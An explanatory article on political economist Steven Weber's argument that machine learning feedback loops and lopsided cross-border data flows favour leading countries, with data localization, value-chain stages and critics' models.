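# Steven Weber on data, machine learning and economic inequality between countries

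## Who Steven Weber is and what he asked about data and development

Steven Weber is an American political economist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how technology markets shape competition between firms and between countries. Economists had long asked whether a country's growth depends on which goods, ideas and people cross its borders, and in which direction. In *Data, development, and growth*, published in the journal *Business and Politics*, Weber (2017) asked the same question about data and answered yes. He continued the argument in shorter pieces in 2018 and 2019, where it rests mostly on machine learning, meaning software that learns to make predictions from large amounts of data.

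### From arms control to open source

Weber trained in history and international development at Washington University and in medicine and political science at Stanford, and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1989, according to an old biography, ITIF's *Steven Weber*. ITIF is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that takes the opposite side from him on data flows. Before turning to technology, he wrote a book about arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. He later founded Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and served as its faculty director. By August 2025 he was Professor of the Graduate School at Berkeley's School of Information and a partner at the firm Breakwater Strategy, according to *Steven Weber*, a profile by the consulting firm Analysis Group. His Scholars Strategy Network profile still lists his role at the cybersecurity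 center as well, which looks out of date.

His best-known book, *The Success of Open Source* (2004), examines why programmers write software that anyone may copy and alter for free, and how such projects hold together. According to MDWiki's *Steven Weber (professor)*, he proposed the concept of "anti-rival" goods in the book. A sandwich is a rival good because if one person eats it, nobody else can. A song is nonrival because any number of people can hear it without using it up. An anti-rival good gains value with each extra user. Open-source software can be anti-rival because some of the people who get it for free also report its faults or write improvements.

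A similar idea returns in his work on data. Weber (2018), in *The U.S. Versus China . . . Versus the Rest?*, a post for the international relations blog *Duck of Minerva*, observed that data products "tend to get better the more they are used". But while everyone can have the version of an open-source program that its users have improved, a product improved by its users' data belongs to a company, which is based in a particular country.

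Weber has taken research money from technology firms, including Google and Microsoft, according to a disclosure in Technical.ly's *Author Archives*. The 2017 article was instead funded by the Hewlett Foundation, through the cybersecurity center, and by the Carnegie Corporation. His conclusions are not ones that a large American platform would obviously want to pay for, which may ease concerns about bias.

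### Raw data out, data products in

The abstract of *Data, development, and growth* begins with the observation that data now account for the most important growth in what crosses borders, ahead of goods, services, ideas and people. A cross-border data flow is the movement of digital data from one country to another, for instance when a phone sends its user's records to a foreign firm's servers. These flows can be lopsided, with some countries mostly sending out raw data, which nobody has yet cleaned, labelled or analysed, and others mostly sending out data products, which are goods or services that firms make by processing data. Weber asks, "Does any of this make a difference in national economic development trajectories?"

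A map application, Weber's own example of a machine learning product in the 2018 post, shows both kinds of trade in a single car journey. Suppose a driver in Accra opens a map made by a Californian company. Ghana exports raw data as her phone reports its position to the company's servers abroad every few seconds. On their own, these reports are close to worthless. Some are wrong because tall buildings distort the signal, and others come from parked cars. The company removes the errors, combines the rest with reports from thousands of other phones and works out how fast traffic is moving on each road. Ghana imports a data product when the company sends the driver a route around a traffic jam.

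Weber puts "imports" and "exports" in quotation marks when he writes about data, with good reason. The driver is not paid for her position reports and may pay nothing for the route. Because neither has a price, no one can calculate a balance of payments in data the way a statistical office does for cloth. Counting bytes does not help much either, because a film takes up far more of them than a year of someone's movements, though the movements may be the data a firm can build a business on.

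Weber has an old comparison in mind. A country that exports raw cotton and buys back shirts leaves the spinning, weaving and tailoring to others, along with the wages and know-how from that work. The question is whether a country that exports position reports and imports routes is in the same situation. Weber's reference list includes Alexander Hamilton's 1791 report to Congress in favour of American manufactures and *Dependency and Development in Latin America*, in which Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto studied economies tied to richer ones.

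Data clearly differ from raw materials such as cotton and oil in one respect, which is that they are nonrival. A bale of cotton shipped to Manchester is no longer in Egypt, and a barrel of oil can be burned only once, but the position reports from Accra can be stored in California and Ghana at the same time, and using one copy does not diminish the other. The Progressive Policy Institute (2017), an American think tank, argued against comparing data to oil because data are reusable, are not scarce, and have little value until someone analyses them. A country that exports data therefore does not use up its supply, and if it loses anything, it loses the chance to do the processing.

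The institute went on to say that a small number of owners cannot control and monopolize data, but this does not follow from nonrivalry. Nonrivalry means that a second firm could use the same records without depriving the first of them, but the second firm may not have access. If one company owns the only complete set of Accra's traffic data and does not share it, a Ghanaian start-up gains nothing from the fact that copying would be free. Much of the later argument about who benefits from data flows depends on this difference between what can be shared and what firms do share.

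### The search for a big idea

Weber approaches the problem through the history of development economics, particularly what he calls "high development theories", mid-twentieth-century theories on which growth depends on economies of scale and on industries that support one another. The economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan gave the standard illustration in 1943. A large modern shoe factory built alone in a poor farming region will probably fail, because its workers will not spend all their wages on shoes and nobody else nearby has money to buy them. If a hundred factories making different things open at once, each one's workers become customers of the others, and all the factories are profitable. A market left to itself may therefore stay poor, because no investor is willing to go first.

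If that is right, governments have a reason to intervene. Their main tool was import substitution, the policy of replacing imports with domestic production, usually behind trade barriers. After the Second World War, many economists doubted that poor countries could grow through trade. According to an essay published by the Washington International Trade Association (WITA), they thought a weaker currency would do little for exports, because foreign demand hardly responded to price, and would make essential machinery more expensive. They preferred limits on the quantity of imports, which would save scarce foreign exchange and give local manufacturers a market.

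Weber dates this era from about 1945 to 1982, the year of Mexico's debt crisis, after which one indebted government after another changed its policies. Economists had begun to lose faith in import substitution by the late 1960s, so his dates fit government policy more closely than economists' views.

The Washington Consensus came next, which Weber dates from about 1982 to 2002. The economist John Williamson set it out in 1990 as a summary of what most economists at the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the US Treasury then agreed on. *Rethinking Growth* lists the main prescriptions, which were much the same for landlocked Uganda as for unstable Argentina: smaller budget deficits, lower tariffs, fewer restrictions on trade and capital, and a larger role for markets. The advice no longer included the idea that industries need each other in order to start.

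Economists still disagree about whether the consensus worked. *Baker Hypothesis* (2021) takes its name from a speech in which US Treasury Secretary James Baker urged developing countries to adopt such reforms. The paper describes one camp that calls the consensus a failure and another that thinks governments either never properly tried it or got positive but modest results.

Weber claims that an era of growth through data now needs its own "big idea", as the two earlier eras had theirs. The phrase matches the title of a 2002 paper he cites, "What's the Big Idea?", in which David Lindauer and Lant Pritchett looked for a third generation of growth policies. Weber gave a more personal motive in his 2018 post. While advising on economic development, especially in the Middle East, he was struck by how few emerging economies had a plausible plan beyond the low-wage manufacturing that had worked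 for Japan, South Korea and China.

Krugman (1995), an economist whom Weber cites heavily, gives a reason for caution about big ideas. In *Cycles of Conventional Wisdom on Economic Development*, he pointed out that around 1960 informed readers were as sure of planning and import substitution as their successors were of free markets. Some 35 years earlier, in the 1920s, the accepted view resembled the Washington Consensus. The profession has swung between these two positions, and a proposal for the data era could easily turn out to be a restatement of one of them.

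Weber seems aware of the danger. He says other writers on data had already been applying high development theory, sometimes without saying so, and he reviews their versions before offering "a different argument". His argument starts from the distinctive features of data, machine learning and the platform firms that use them, especially a feedback loop in which better products bring in more users and so more data. He then turns to policy, including import substitution, which most economists had abandoned decades earlier.

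### Country X and Company G

Weber illustrates the policy choice with a thought experiment. Country X passes a law that requires companies to store its citizens' data within its borders. Company G, which serves those citizens, must now build a data center there. The law is an example of data localization, a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside a country.

Someone trained in high development theory would see the data center as a possible first factory that could help Country X develop. It needs a building, a great deal of electricity and some technicians, and local suppliers and software firms might grow up around it, each making the next one more viable. It is also a form of import substitution, since X now produces at home a storage service that it used to get from abroad.

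How reasonable the hope is depends on what a data center does. *What the Machine Learning Value Chain Means for Geopolitics* (Stanton, Lung and colleagues, 2019), a later paper that Weber co-wrote, divides the making of a machine learning product into five stages: collecting data, storing them, preparing them, training an algorithm on them and developing an application. Collection already happened in Country X, because its citizens carried the phones, and its law moves storage there too. But storage takes a lot of capital and little labour, whereas preparation is labour-intensive, and a pure storage rule doesn't require Company G to clean the data, train its algorithms or write its applications in X.

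The exact wording of the law therefore matters a good deal. *Data Flows and Data Localisation*, from the Indian economic research institute ICRIER, distinguishes degrees of strictness. Under the mild form, called mirroring, a company keeps a copy of the data inside the country and may send another abroad. This is possible only because data, unlike cotton, are nonrival. Under the strict form, the data may not leave at all, and the company must also process and analyse them in the country. A mirroring law would bring servers to Country X but leave Company G's product much as it was. A strict law might draw in more of the later stages, or it might persuade Company G that X is not worth the trouble.

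China is one real counterpart to Country X. Stanton and colleagues cite its 2017 legislation requiring foreign companies to store Chinese customers' data inside China, which in their view left outsiders largely unable to use those data in services for anyone else. But China is an unusual case because its market is so large that foreign firms will put up with a lot to stay in it, while a country of five million people doesn't have that leverage over Company G.

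Governments have also moved beyond Weber's version. Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, describes states that require both local servers and local companies to run them, which he calls "data localization squared". Under such a law, a firm from Country X would build the data center instead of Company G. The motive has also shifted from growth towards fear of foreign surveillance. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, offer an early estimate of whether these laws bring in data centers, finding an average effect that is positive but imprecise.

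### Three answers

Because Weber took localization seriously as a policy, readers have tended to group him with its supporters. A background paper for the Pathways Commission (2021), an Oxford-based group on technology and development, contrasted global digital firms, which say that restrictions on data harm the economy, with "data protectionist/interventionist" voices. It placed Weber's article in the second group because of its concern that dominant actors would take most of the gains. That label overstates his position. In 2018 he wrote that countries were right to worry about imbalances in data flows, but he left each government to decide on localization, subsidies for national champions and limits on foreign investment. UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2021* (2021), from the United Nations trade and development body, found that the international debate was at an impasse and positions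 were polarized.

Supporters of free data flows, such as ITIF (2019), argue that the value of data comes from how people use them, not where they are stored, so open flows and wide adoption of digital tools leave every country better off. Weber argues that these flows favour whoever already leads in machine learning, and that countries that export raw data and buy back the products made from them can fall further behind. Others think it matters more who controls the data centers and cloud services. Britain's Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy (CITP) says trade increasingly depends on this infrastructure, and the World Bank's *Data as a Commodity* reports that it tends to cluster in a few hubs.

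## Weber's argument that machine learning favours the countries already ahead

Weber's claim that data flows favour the leaders depends on how machine learning products improve. In his 2018 post, he argued that a firm ahead in machine learning today will probably improve faster than the firms behind it, so its lead should grow.

### A lead that feeds on itself

Weber gives the example of a map application that drivers choose over its rivals because it predicts traffic well. More drivers send more position reports, which the company's engineers can use to train more accurate algorithms. The improved map then attracts more drivers. This positive feedback loop can run quickly, because a company can update a data product every day, while a carmaker needs years to bring out a new model.

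The loop could be weak in two places. Drivers may not notice that one map is slightly more accurate than another, or may not bother to switch. And the ten-millionth report from the same road may improve the algorithm very little.

Weber accepted that no such loop runs forever. But unless someone could explain why, when and how it would slow down, he thought people were right to worry about natural monopolies, markets in which a single supplier can outdo any group of competitors. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the optimists, but the case for worrying depends on how much extra data improve a product, and Weber's post includes no measurement of this.

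A small calculation, which is not Weber's, makes the point clearer. Suppose two map companies start with 60 and 40 units of data. In each round 100 new users arrive, and each of them supplies one unit of data to the company they choose. The users divide in proportion to each company's data raised to a power *a*. If L is the leader's data and F is the follower's, then:

leader's share of new users = L^a / (L^a + F^a)

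The power *a* reflects both how much data improve the map and how readily drivers switch to a better one. With *a* = 2, new users in the first round split in the ratio of 60² (3,600) to 40² (1,600), so the leader gets 3,600 out of 5,200, or 69 percent. The companies now hold about 129 and 71 units, and the gap keeps widening.

| Power *a* | Leader's share, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
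| 0.5 | 55% | 54% | 53% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 77% | 83% |

Every row of the table involves a loop, since more users always mean more data and a better map. But the leader pulls away only if *a* is greater than 1. If *a* is exactly 1, the lead lasts but does not grow, and if it is less than 1, the follower slowly closes the gap. Weber shows that a loop exists, but not which row describes the real world, and economists disagree about how soon extra data stop helping.

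Even with *a* = 2, the follower's map does not get worse, because its data grow from 40 units to 71, then 94, then 111. A company in that position may go bankrupt, because it has to pay its costs out of a shrinking share of the market. A country in a similar position could have better maps every year and still fall further behind. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether harm is judged by the country's income or its rank.

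### From the leading company to the leading country

Weber wrote that the same logic could apply to countries as well as companies, depending on how data and algorithms move across borders. Something would have to keep the benefits in one country, because a company can in principle hire people and open offices anywhere.

Weber's main explanation is talent, which he thought at least as important as the data. The company with the most sophisticated products can offer researchers good pay, the best data sets, the hardest problems, the largest audience for their work and other leading scientists as colleagues. A start-up in Accra might match the salary with foreign investment, but it could not match the rest. Venture capitalists, basic research and specialised lawyers and marketers then gather around the same companies, which makes the place more attractive to the next company. Economists call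 this a cluster, and Silicon Valley is the obvious example.

He also borrowed the term "meta-ideas" from the growth economist Paul Romer, meaning ideas about how to support the production and sale of other ideas. Romer's example was letting people live close together in cities, where they learn from one another. For machine learning, Weber had in mind questions such as how the law should treat ownership of algorithms and which labour market institutions would help companies find the people they need. He thought that countries could only work out the answers through trial and error in real markets, and that those with the most machine learning companies would get the most practice.

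This part of the argument is weaker than the part about talent. A meta-idea is nonrival, like data. Once one country has learned by trial and error how to write a good law on software ownership, another can copy the law and skip the errors. Latecomers have often done this. Japan's government, for example, studied European legal codes in the nineteenth century before writing its own. Weber needs to explain why other countries wouldn't pick up such lessons, and the post doesn't do so. The reference list of *Data, development, and growth* includes a 1993 paper by Romer with two strategies for development in its title, "using ideas and producing ideas". A country that used other people's meta-ideas well might not need to invent its own.

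Weber's last supporting point is that algorithms don't wear out as sneakers do or rust as bridges do. His example is an autonomous car, whose tires get worse with every kilometre while its software gets better. He expected the gain in the car's value to go "almost certainly" to whoever supplies the software. Tires are a commodity, which many firms make to much the same standard and sell on price, so a country that makes them would earn little from the car's improvement.

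Software does age, however, as its data goes out of date. A map trained on last year's traffic will send drivers towards roads that have since closed, so its maker needs fresh data to keep it accurate. This lets a lead grow faster but also makes it easier to lose. If only the latest round's data counted in the calculation above, the leader's share with *a* = 2 would rise from 69 to 84 and then 96 percent. But a newcomer that won a single round, perhaps by inventing a better method, would take the lead at once.

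Weber's "almost certainly" also depends on the software maker having few competitors. If five companies sold equally good driving software, they would have to cut their prices, and much of the benefit would go to passengers, including those in countries that produce no software. Weber could reply that the feedback loop prevents this by leaving one or two companies far ahead. His claim about who profits would then depend on the loop being strong, and the tire example adds no independent evidence for that claim.

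Weber and Stanton (2019), in *The World Isn’t Ready for AI to Upend the Global Economy*, argued that machine learning matters more than a single new industry would because it can improve almost any industry. Making a car or deciding whether a skin cell is malignant involves thousands of steps, each of which could be done better or in a different order. Nobody can try every combination, but an algorithm can predict which changes are likely to help. A country with the best algorithms could therefore become more productive at making cars, clothes and medicines as well as maps. Other countries could benefit too, though, because a factory in Vietnam, for example, can also buy the software.

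### Where each country stands in the value chain

In August 2019, Stanton, Weber and four colleagues published an article that moves from the theory to a rough map of who does what in the machine learning value chain. They looked for a measure of each of the chain's five stages, from collecting data to developing applications, and used it to compare countries or regions.

The numbers are old now, but they show how uneven the chain looked at the time. The authors measured data collection by the number of people with mobile devices. China had the most, with 1.22 billion, and India was second with 0.44 billion. They measured storage by the number of very large, or "hyperscale", data centers, 40 percent of which were in the United States or belonged to American companies. Training an algorithm takes specialised chips, especially graphics processing units (GPUs). American companies sold all the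 GPUs in 2017 and 2018, although most of the factories were in Asia.

Stanton and colleagues then sorted countries into three groups:

- **Fast movers** were investing in most or all of the stages. The authors named China and the United States.
- **Moderate movers** had picked particular stages. Germany, Japan and Taiwan were spending on equipment such as data centers and supercomputers, while Australia and South Korea were spending on research and education.
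- **Slow starters** had not yet invested much in any stage. Most developing countries were in this group.

They noted two exceptions among developing countries. Brazil had won a small share of the data center market thanks to cheap electricity, and Kenya could collect a lot of data because 83 percent of its people were online.

The Kenyan case reveals a problem with the first measure. Counting phones or internet users shows where data come from, but not who ends up with them. If Kenyans mostly use American applications, American companies collect the data. The authors observed that applications matter especially because they produce new user data for training algorithms. The last stage of the chain therefore supplies the first, and the application's owner controls the loop. A country with many phones may still do no more than supply data.

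India is harder to place, and the authors did not put it in any of the groups. It ranked second in the world for mobile devices and for graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, with 2.6 million such graduates in 2016. It seemed to have the two things the 2018 post treats as most important, data and talent. But the post predicts that the best of those graduates will want to work for the leading companies, most of which were outside India.

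### Is data labelling a first step or a dead end?

Stanton and colleagues thought the most immediate opportunities for the slow starters were in data collection and labelling. Labellers mark examples by hand so that an algorithm can learn from them. To build a program that tells male faces from female ones, for instance, a company first pays people to sort a sample of photographs. The authors thought this work especially suitable for developing countries where English is not the first language, because a worker does not need English to sort pictures. They said it offered hope of a more inclusive machine learning economy.

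Two months later, Weber and Stanton, the article's lead author, took a much bleaker view. They said labelling might be machine learning's closest equivalent to the low-wage factory, but it adds very little value, anyone with an internet connection can do it, and it teaches workers almost nothing that would help them design algorithms.

The two statements can both be true, since labelling can bring in some money without leading to anything better. But the hope in the August article matters little unless labelling does lead to something better, and the October interview gives good reasons to doubt that it does. The low barrier to entry, which the August article presents as an advantage, is also why the pay is low, because if a worker in Manila asks for more, the company can find someone in Caracas.

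The August article's own figures also cast doubt on the idea that labelling work is an opening for poor countries. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks that the authors called the largest source of labelling work, 75 percent of workers in 2018 were in the United States, 16 percent in India and 0.35 percent in the Philippines. These figures cover only one American platform, and labelling companies elsewhere may have had a different mix of workers.

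### Why he expected the gap between countries to widen again

Weber contrasted his forecast with the decades after 1990, when poorer countries began to catch up with rich ones. In *The Great Convergence* (2016), the economist Richard Baldwin attributed this to cheap communication, which let companies in rich countries move parts of their production to places with low wages while still supervising the work from home. Their know-how moved with the jobs. Inequality rose within many countries but fell between them, and China's growth accounted for a good part of the change.

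Weber and Stanton expected machine learning to do the opposite. They thought first-mover advantages, feedback loops and small groups of very talented people would create "superstar economies" that pulled away from the rest, much as the San Francisco Bay Area had pulled away from rural California. The comparison is useful but only partly supports their argument, because rural Californians can move to San Francisco and share a state government that taxes software companies and pays for rural schools. People in a poor country usually have neither advantage, so a gap between countries could do more harm than the same gap within California.

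They also thought knowledge would travel less freely than it had in Baldwin's era. IBM had once promoted the idea that work should go to whoever can do it best, in any country. But governments had reasons to keep machine learning know-how at home, because the technology has military uses and they expected it to give whoever led a lasting advantage. This part of the forecast depends more on political decisions than on the technology.

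Weber's other reason for pessimism was that low-wage manufacturing, the East Asian route out of poverty, seemed to be failing. Countries had once started with simple goods and moved on to more complex ones. He thought it was getting harder to start because robots were making cheap labour less valuable, and some factories were already returning to the United States. He also found it hard to imagine how a country would get from sewing shirts to writing algorithms.

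These two claims need different evidence. The first is about automation and could be true even if data had no feedback loop. The second is about skills, and Weber presents it as something he finds hard to see, which does not demonstrate it. In 1960, people might have found it just as hard to see how South Korea would get from making wigs and plywood to making memory chips. By October 2019 Weber was more certain, writing with Stanton that poor countries could "no longer count on" low-cost manufacturing as a first step.

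In their view, middle-income countries might do little better, because they have capital to invest but no obvious place to invest it. In the 2018 post, Weber raised the same doubt about rich countries such as France and Italy. He could not see either producing a competitor to Google or Baidu, the Chinese search company, without subsidies and protection on a historic scale. The alternative was to settle for consuming other countries' data products. That might suit ordinary shoppers, but he wondered how such a country would build modern weapons once algorithms mattered more than steel.

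### What governments should do

Weber's firmest advice is that governments should work out which stages of the value chain matter most and which they could realistically enter, and then make policy accordingly. He recommends neither localization nor subsidies. Stanton and colleagues add that development agencies should help poor countries with this analysis, and that researchers should find out which stage creates the most value. The call for research suggests that nobody yet knew, in which case no government could know which stage to subsidise.

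Their one clue was that computer hardware may be obsolete in three years, while a well-trained data scientist can be useful for decades and may improve with experience. This counts against a policy like Country X's, whose localization law brings it a data center full of machines that soon need replacing, and seems to favour spending on education instead. But Weber argued in 2018 that talent gathers around the leading companies. If so, a poor country that trains data scientists may be paying to educate people who will work in California, a problem he doesn't resolve.

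Weber and Stanton list several things a government can keep at least partly inside its borders. It can restrict exports of data and access to specialised chips, use visa rules to limit the movement of top researchers, and encourage local markets for certain products. It could even bring some technologies back into the public sector, though not easily or cheaply. Weber and Stanton do not say that governments should do these things. Most of these measures are of little use to a poor country, which has no advanced chips to withhold and few researchers whom others want to hire. It does have its citizens' data, which helps explain why data localization attracts governments with few other options.

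The leading countries also have a reason to care, because Weber and Stanton warn that countries that see no chance of catching up may decide to attack instead. One method suggested in the 2018 post is tampering with the data used to train a rival's algorithms. Weber and Stanton conclude that there is not yet a formula for development through machine learning, as there was in the industrial age. This is a modest conclusion, given that Weber had called for a new "big idea" in 2017.

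### Choosing a bloc

A country too small to start its own loop might still choose which one to join. In *Bloc by Bloc*, Weber (2019) argued that the world was dividing into competing regions, held together more by shared rules and standards than by territory. The United States and China would write the rules for two of them, and the European Union possibly for a third. Every other country would choose a rule-maker to follow, not necessarily a neighbour. The book is mainly for managers, and advises international companies to build a complete and largely independent organisation in each region. Weber thought such a world could be more prosperous than the old one, but also more dangerous.

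A developing country choosing a bloc would partly be choosing which leading companies could use its citizens' data to improve their products. In return, it might get access to advanced technology, which Weber expected the superpowers to share among their allies. He doesn't say what terms a small country should ask for, or whether it could change sides later. It would probably have the most bargaining power before it joined.

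In *Data, Rivalry and Government Power*, a 2019 essay for the journal *Global Asia*, Weber and Nicholas expected machine learning to start a new era of rivalry, above all between the United States and China. Weber's emphasis was different in the 2018 post, where he suggested that this contest might matter less than the two countries' relations with everyone else. Other scholars have since taken up the idea of blocs. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* describes "techno-blocs" that states form through chip export controls, infrastructure partnerships and bans on foreign platforms. He sees them as a response to the power of the few private companies that control what AI developers need, whereas Weber started from competition between countries.

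### What he has written since

Two later documents touch on these questions indirectly. In September 2020 the Trump administration was trying to ban TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, partly because it feared that the Chinese government would get Americans' data. TikTok hired Weber as an expert witness. Weber (2020), in *Declaration of Professor Steven Weber*, told the court that he saw no evident national security reason for a ban. He said that TikTok kept American users' data separate and encrypted, that a team in the United States held the keys, and that the remaining risks were common to the whole industry.

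His testimony concerned security, not growth, so it does not contradict the earlier work. It does suggest that he would judge a foreign company by who can access its data, not simply by where its owners live. TikTok is also an awkward example for the feedback loop. Weber himself describes its growth in the United States as explosive, although YouTube and Facebook had been collecting data on American viewers for many years. But its owner was a large company from the other superpower, where he would have expected a serious challenger to come from.

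In February 2026 Weber published *New Technology, Same Story*, an opinion piece about Microsoft, in CPO Magazine. He called the AI race "hypercompetitive" and wrote that customers reward the best models while weaker competitors quickly fall behind. Microsoft was his example of a weak competitor. Only 3.3 percent of customers for its office software were paying for Copilot, its AI assistant, and subscribers were increasingly choosing ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. He accused Microsoft of making up for this by forcing customers to buy Copilot as part of more expensive packages. Microsoft and Google have both funded his research.

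Weber does not discuss data loops or countries in the piece, and he does not withdraw anything he wrote earlier. But Microsoft had hundreds of millions of office users to learn from, which should have given it a great advantage by the simple logic of the 2018 post. Weber attributes its trouble to a product that was not good enough. The market power he objects to comes from contracts and bundled prices, which a competition authority can forbid, not from a lead in data.

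## Other views of who gains when data cross borders

Weber's critics offer different alternatives to his forecast. ITIF thinks open data flows help everyone, and one group of economists has built a model in which poor countries gain the most. Others agree that the present arrangement is unequal but blame something other than Weber's feedback loop.

### What a farmer needs from a smartphone

Nigel Cory argued for free data flows in ITIF's *The False Appeal of Data Nationalism* (2019). He questioned the value of the data center that a country like Weber's Country X gets from a localization law. Data centers contain costly hardware, usually imported, and need few people to run them. The property firm CBRE estimated in 2015 that a typical American data center creates between 5 and 30 permanent jobs. Apple's billion-dollar center in North Carolina employed 50 people full-time and supported another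 250 jobs nearby, in work such as security and maintenance. The investment came to more than $3 million per job, even counting all 300.

Cory thinks using digital tools brings larger gains than making them. A farmer who checks the weather and crop prices on a phone gains nothing if the phone is local but costs more and works less well. He cites a review of more than 50 studies from 1987 to 2002, which found that productivity grew faster where firms and countries invested more in information technology. His best example of why data should cross borders may be rare diseases, because one country may have too few patients for researchers to learn much from its records alone.

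Some of ITIF's donors have a stake in the matter. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, along with companies that mainly use technology, such as Walmart and Pfizer. Their support is a reason to check ITIF's figures but isn't enough reason to dismiss them.

Weber could accept most of this. He and his co-authors also thought that storage employs few people. Cory also states some of Weber's premises, including that data often gain most of their value when a company combines them. He adds that algorithms generally become more valuable with larger training sets, and platforms with more users. Cory concludes that governments should not limit the size of platforms, but on Weber's premises it matters which company combines the data and where it employs its engineers.

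The example of the farmer's phone doesn't settle this, because it shows only that a country is better off with good foreign technology than without it, which Weber can accept. The productivity studies likewise compare having more technology with having less, and don't compare countries that buy it with countries that sell it. Cory has a good argument against Country X's law, but a weaker one against the worry that motivates it.

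### A model in which the latecomer gains most

Chang, Cong and colleagues (2025) go further than ITIF in *Production, Trade, and Cross-Border Data Flows*. In their model, first published in 2023, the country that uses data less gains more from data flows than its partner does.

The model has two countries. Households generate raw data as they consume, and sell them to a data company in their own country, although they dislike the loss of privacy. The data company pays workers to turn the raw data into "working data" that manufacturers can use. It sells one version at home and another abroad, and because data are nonrival, the same raw data serve for both. Manufacturers then make goods according to a formula, given here with the authors' values for capital and labour:

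output = A × (D^x × K)^(1/3) × N^(2/3)

D is the manufacturer's stock of working data, K is its capital, N is its labour and A is general productivity. The exponent x measures how much data matter in production. Doubling the data raises output by 26 percent if x is 1, but by only 12 percent if x is 0.5. Chang and colleagues call a country with a low x "data-light" and one with a high x "data-intensive".

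Once data can cross borders, the data-light country supplies more of the raw data and the data-intensive country uses more of the working data. This lopsided pattern worries Weber, but both countries can be better off. The data-light country gets a bigger market for its goods and can use foreign working data. The data-intensive country may lose from trade in goods alone, because its goods are cheap and its partner's are expensive, so it has to export a lot to pay for its imports. Access to its partner's data can make up for that loss.

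The table shows how high x must be in one country for both countries to prefer trade to isolation when x is 1 in the other.

| What crosses the border | Range of x in which both countries gain |
|---|---|
| Goods only | 0.75 to 1.22 |
| Goods, plus data sent to the other country | 0.47 to 1.27 |
| Goods, plus data in both directions | 0.48 to 1.61 |

A country with an x of 0.6 would find no partner willing to trade only goods, but would find one if it also exported data, even if it got no data back. A country with an x of 0.3 would find no partner in any of the three cases. The poorest countries' problem in this model is therefore that no country wants to trade with them, not that their trading partners exploit them.

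A country can gain and still fall further behind. If a poor country's income rises from 10 to 11 while a rich one's rises from 50 to 60, the rich country goes from 5 times as rich as the poor one to about 5.5 times. The latecomer's larger gain in the model is measured in welfare rather than income, so the income gap could still widen. Under the model's settings, a little extra consumption is worth four times as much to a household that consumes half as much. The data-intensive country also still produces more goods.

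In Chang and colleagues' 2023 version, a temporary rise in productivity in the data-intensive country increases consumption in both countries but widens the gap in production. Chang and colleagues warn in the later draft that the latecomer's advantage may not turn into lasting growth, because data-intensive countries will go on accumulating working data and most poor countries cannot afford the investment needed to use data equally well.

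Weber's premises also allow an objection to the model. The value of x is fixed, so a country never gets better at using data by using more of them, which leaves out much of Weber's feedback loop. The 2023 version leaves such improvement to future research. In the model, data companies also earn no profit because competitors can enter freely, whereas Weber expects one or two companies to dominate.

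The most important difference is who does the processing. In the equations, the data-light country's own workers turn its raw data into working data before export, and its households receive payment. In the Accra example, the Californian company cleans the driver's position reports itself and gives her only a free route in return. Chang and colleagues allow for payment in the form of free or cheaper services, but the data-cleaning jobs are still in California. Their model therefore supports exporting prepared data more strongly than exporting raw data.

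Free data flows are not always best in the model either. In a version with two identical countries, one that faces high barriers to its goods can do best by restricting its data exports, as long as the other country's data barriers are low. All these results are illustrations, because hardly anyone has measured the data economy and the authors had to choose several of the model's data settings themselves.

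### Why better prediction has a ceiling

Weber's loop needs extra data to keep improving the product. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, explain why the improvements should shrink. They treat data as a tool for prediction. Each firm in their model has to choose a way of working, and the best choice keeps changing. The further a firm is from the best choice, the worse its product. Data help it to guess better:

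average squared error = 1 / knowledge + unpredictable part

"Knowledge" here means the precision of the firm's forecast, which rises as it collects data. A mapping firm can learn from its data that a road is usually jammed on Fridays, but not that a lorry will overturn there tomorrow. Suppose such unpredictable events add 1 to the forecast's average squared error. A firm with a knowledge of 1 then has an average squared error of 2, which falls to 1.5 when its knowledge doubles to 2, to 1.25 at 4 and to 1.125 at 8. Each doubling brings half the improvement of the one before, and no amount of data can push the error below 1.

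Data alone could keep an economy growing only if today's data made the future perfectly predictable and a firm with perfect forecasts could produce without limit. Both conditions are unlikely. Farboodi and Veldkamp also fitted the model to the American economy. They estimate that unlimited data would have raised output by almost 30 percent in 2003 but by only 12 percent in 2018, when firms already had much of the benefit.

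A large stock of knowledge also loses value faster than a small one, because precise knowledge of a changing world soon goes out of date. If conditions drift with a variance of 0.1 each period, a firm with a knowledge stock of 1 loses about 9 percent of it, while a firm with a stock of 10 loses half. The leader therefore needs a lot of new data just to keep its stock from shrinking.

In the earlier example of two map companies, if returns diminish (a power *a* of 0.5), the leader's share of new users falls from 55 to 53 percent over three rounds. The leader then has 222 units of data and the follower has 178. The leader's advantage has grown from 20 units to 44, but the ratio of its data to the follower's has fallen from 1.5 to 1.25. If knowledge grows in proportion to data, the difference between the two maps' squared errors has shrunk by 87 percent, so drivers might soon be unable to tell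 which map is better.

In 2018 Weber asked for an explanation of why, when and how the loop would slow down. Farboodi and Veldkamp explain why and how, but when it slows depends on the product. Predicting traffic on a few main roads may take little data, while recognising a rare disease may take more than anyone has.

Farboodi and Veldkamp's model also allows for increasing returns early on. A firm with little data makes a poor product, so it sells little and collects little new data. They call this a poverty trap. A firm may have to sell at a loss to escape it. They compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became very profitable.

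Firms that start late also grow more slowly. When all firms are short of data, good products are scarce and sell for high prices, which helps every firm grow. A latecomer faces low prices because the other firms have already grown. The model is about firms in one competitive industry, not countries, but a start-up in Accra looks a lot like the latecomer. With some settings of the model, the trap disappears because diminishing returns are stronger from the beginning.

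The ceiling also disappears if firms use data for research, because data can support growth indefinitely when each discovery builds on the last. Weber could base his argument on this exception, since he and Stanton valued machine learning partly because it can find better ways of making almost anything. He could add that a leading company can spend the profits from an old product on a new one whose returns are still increasing. Followers would then catch up only in markets that the leader had already moved beyond.

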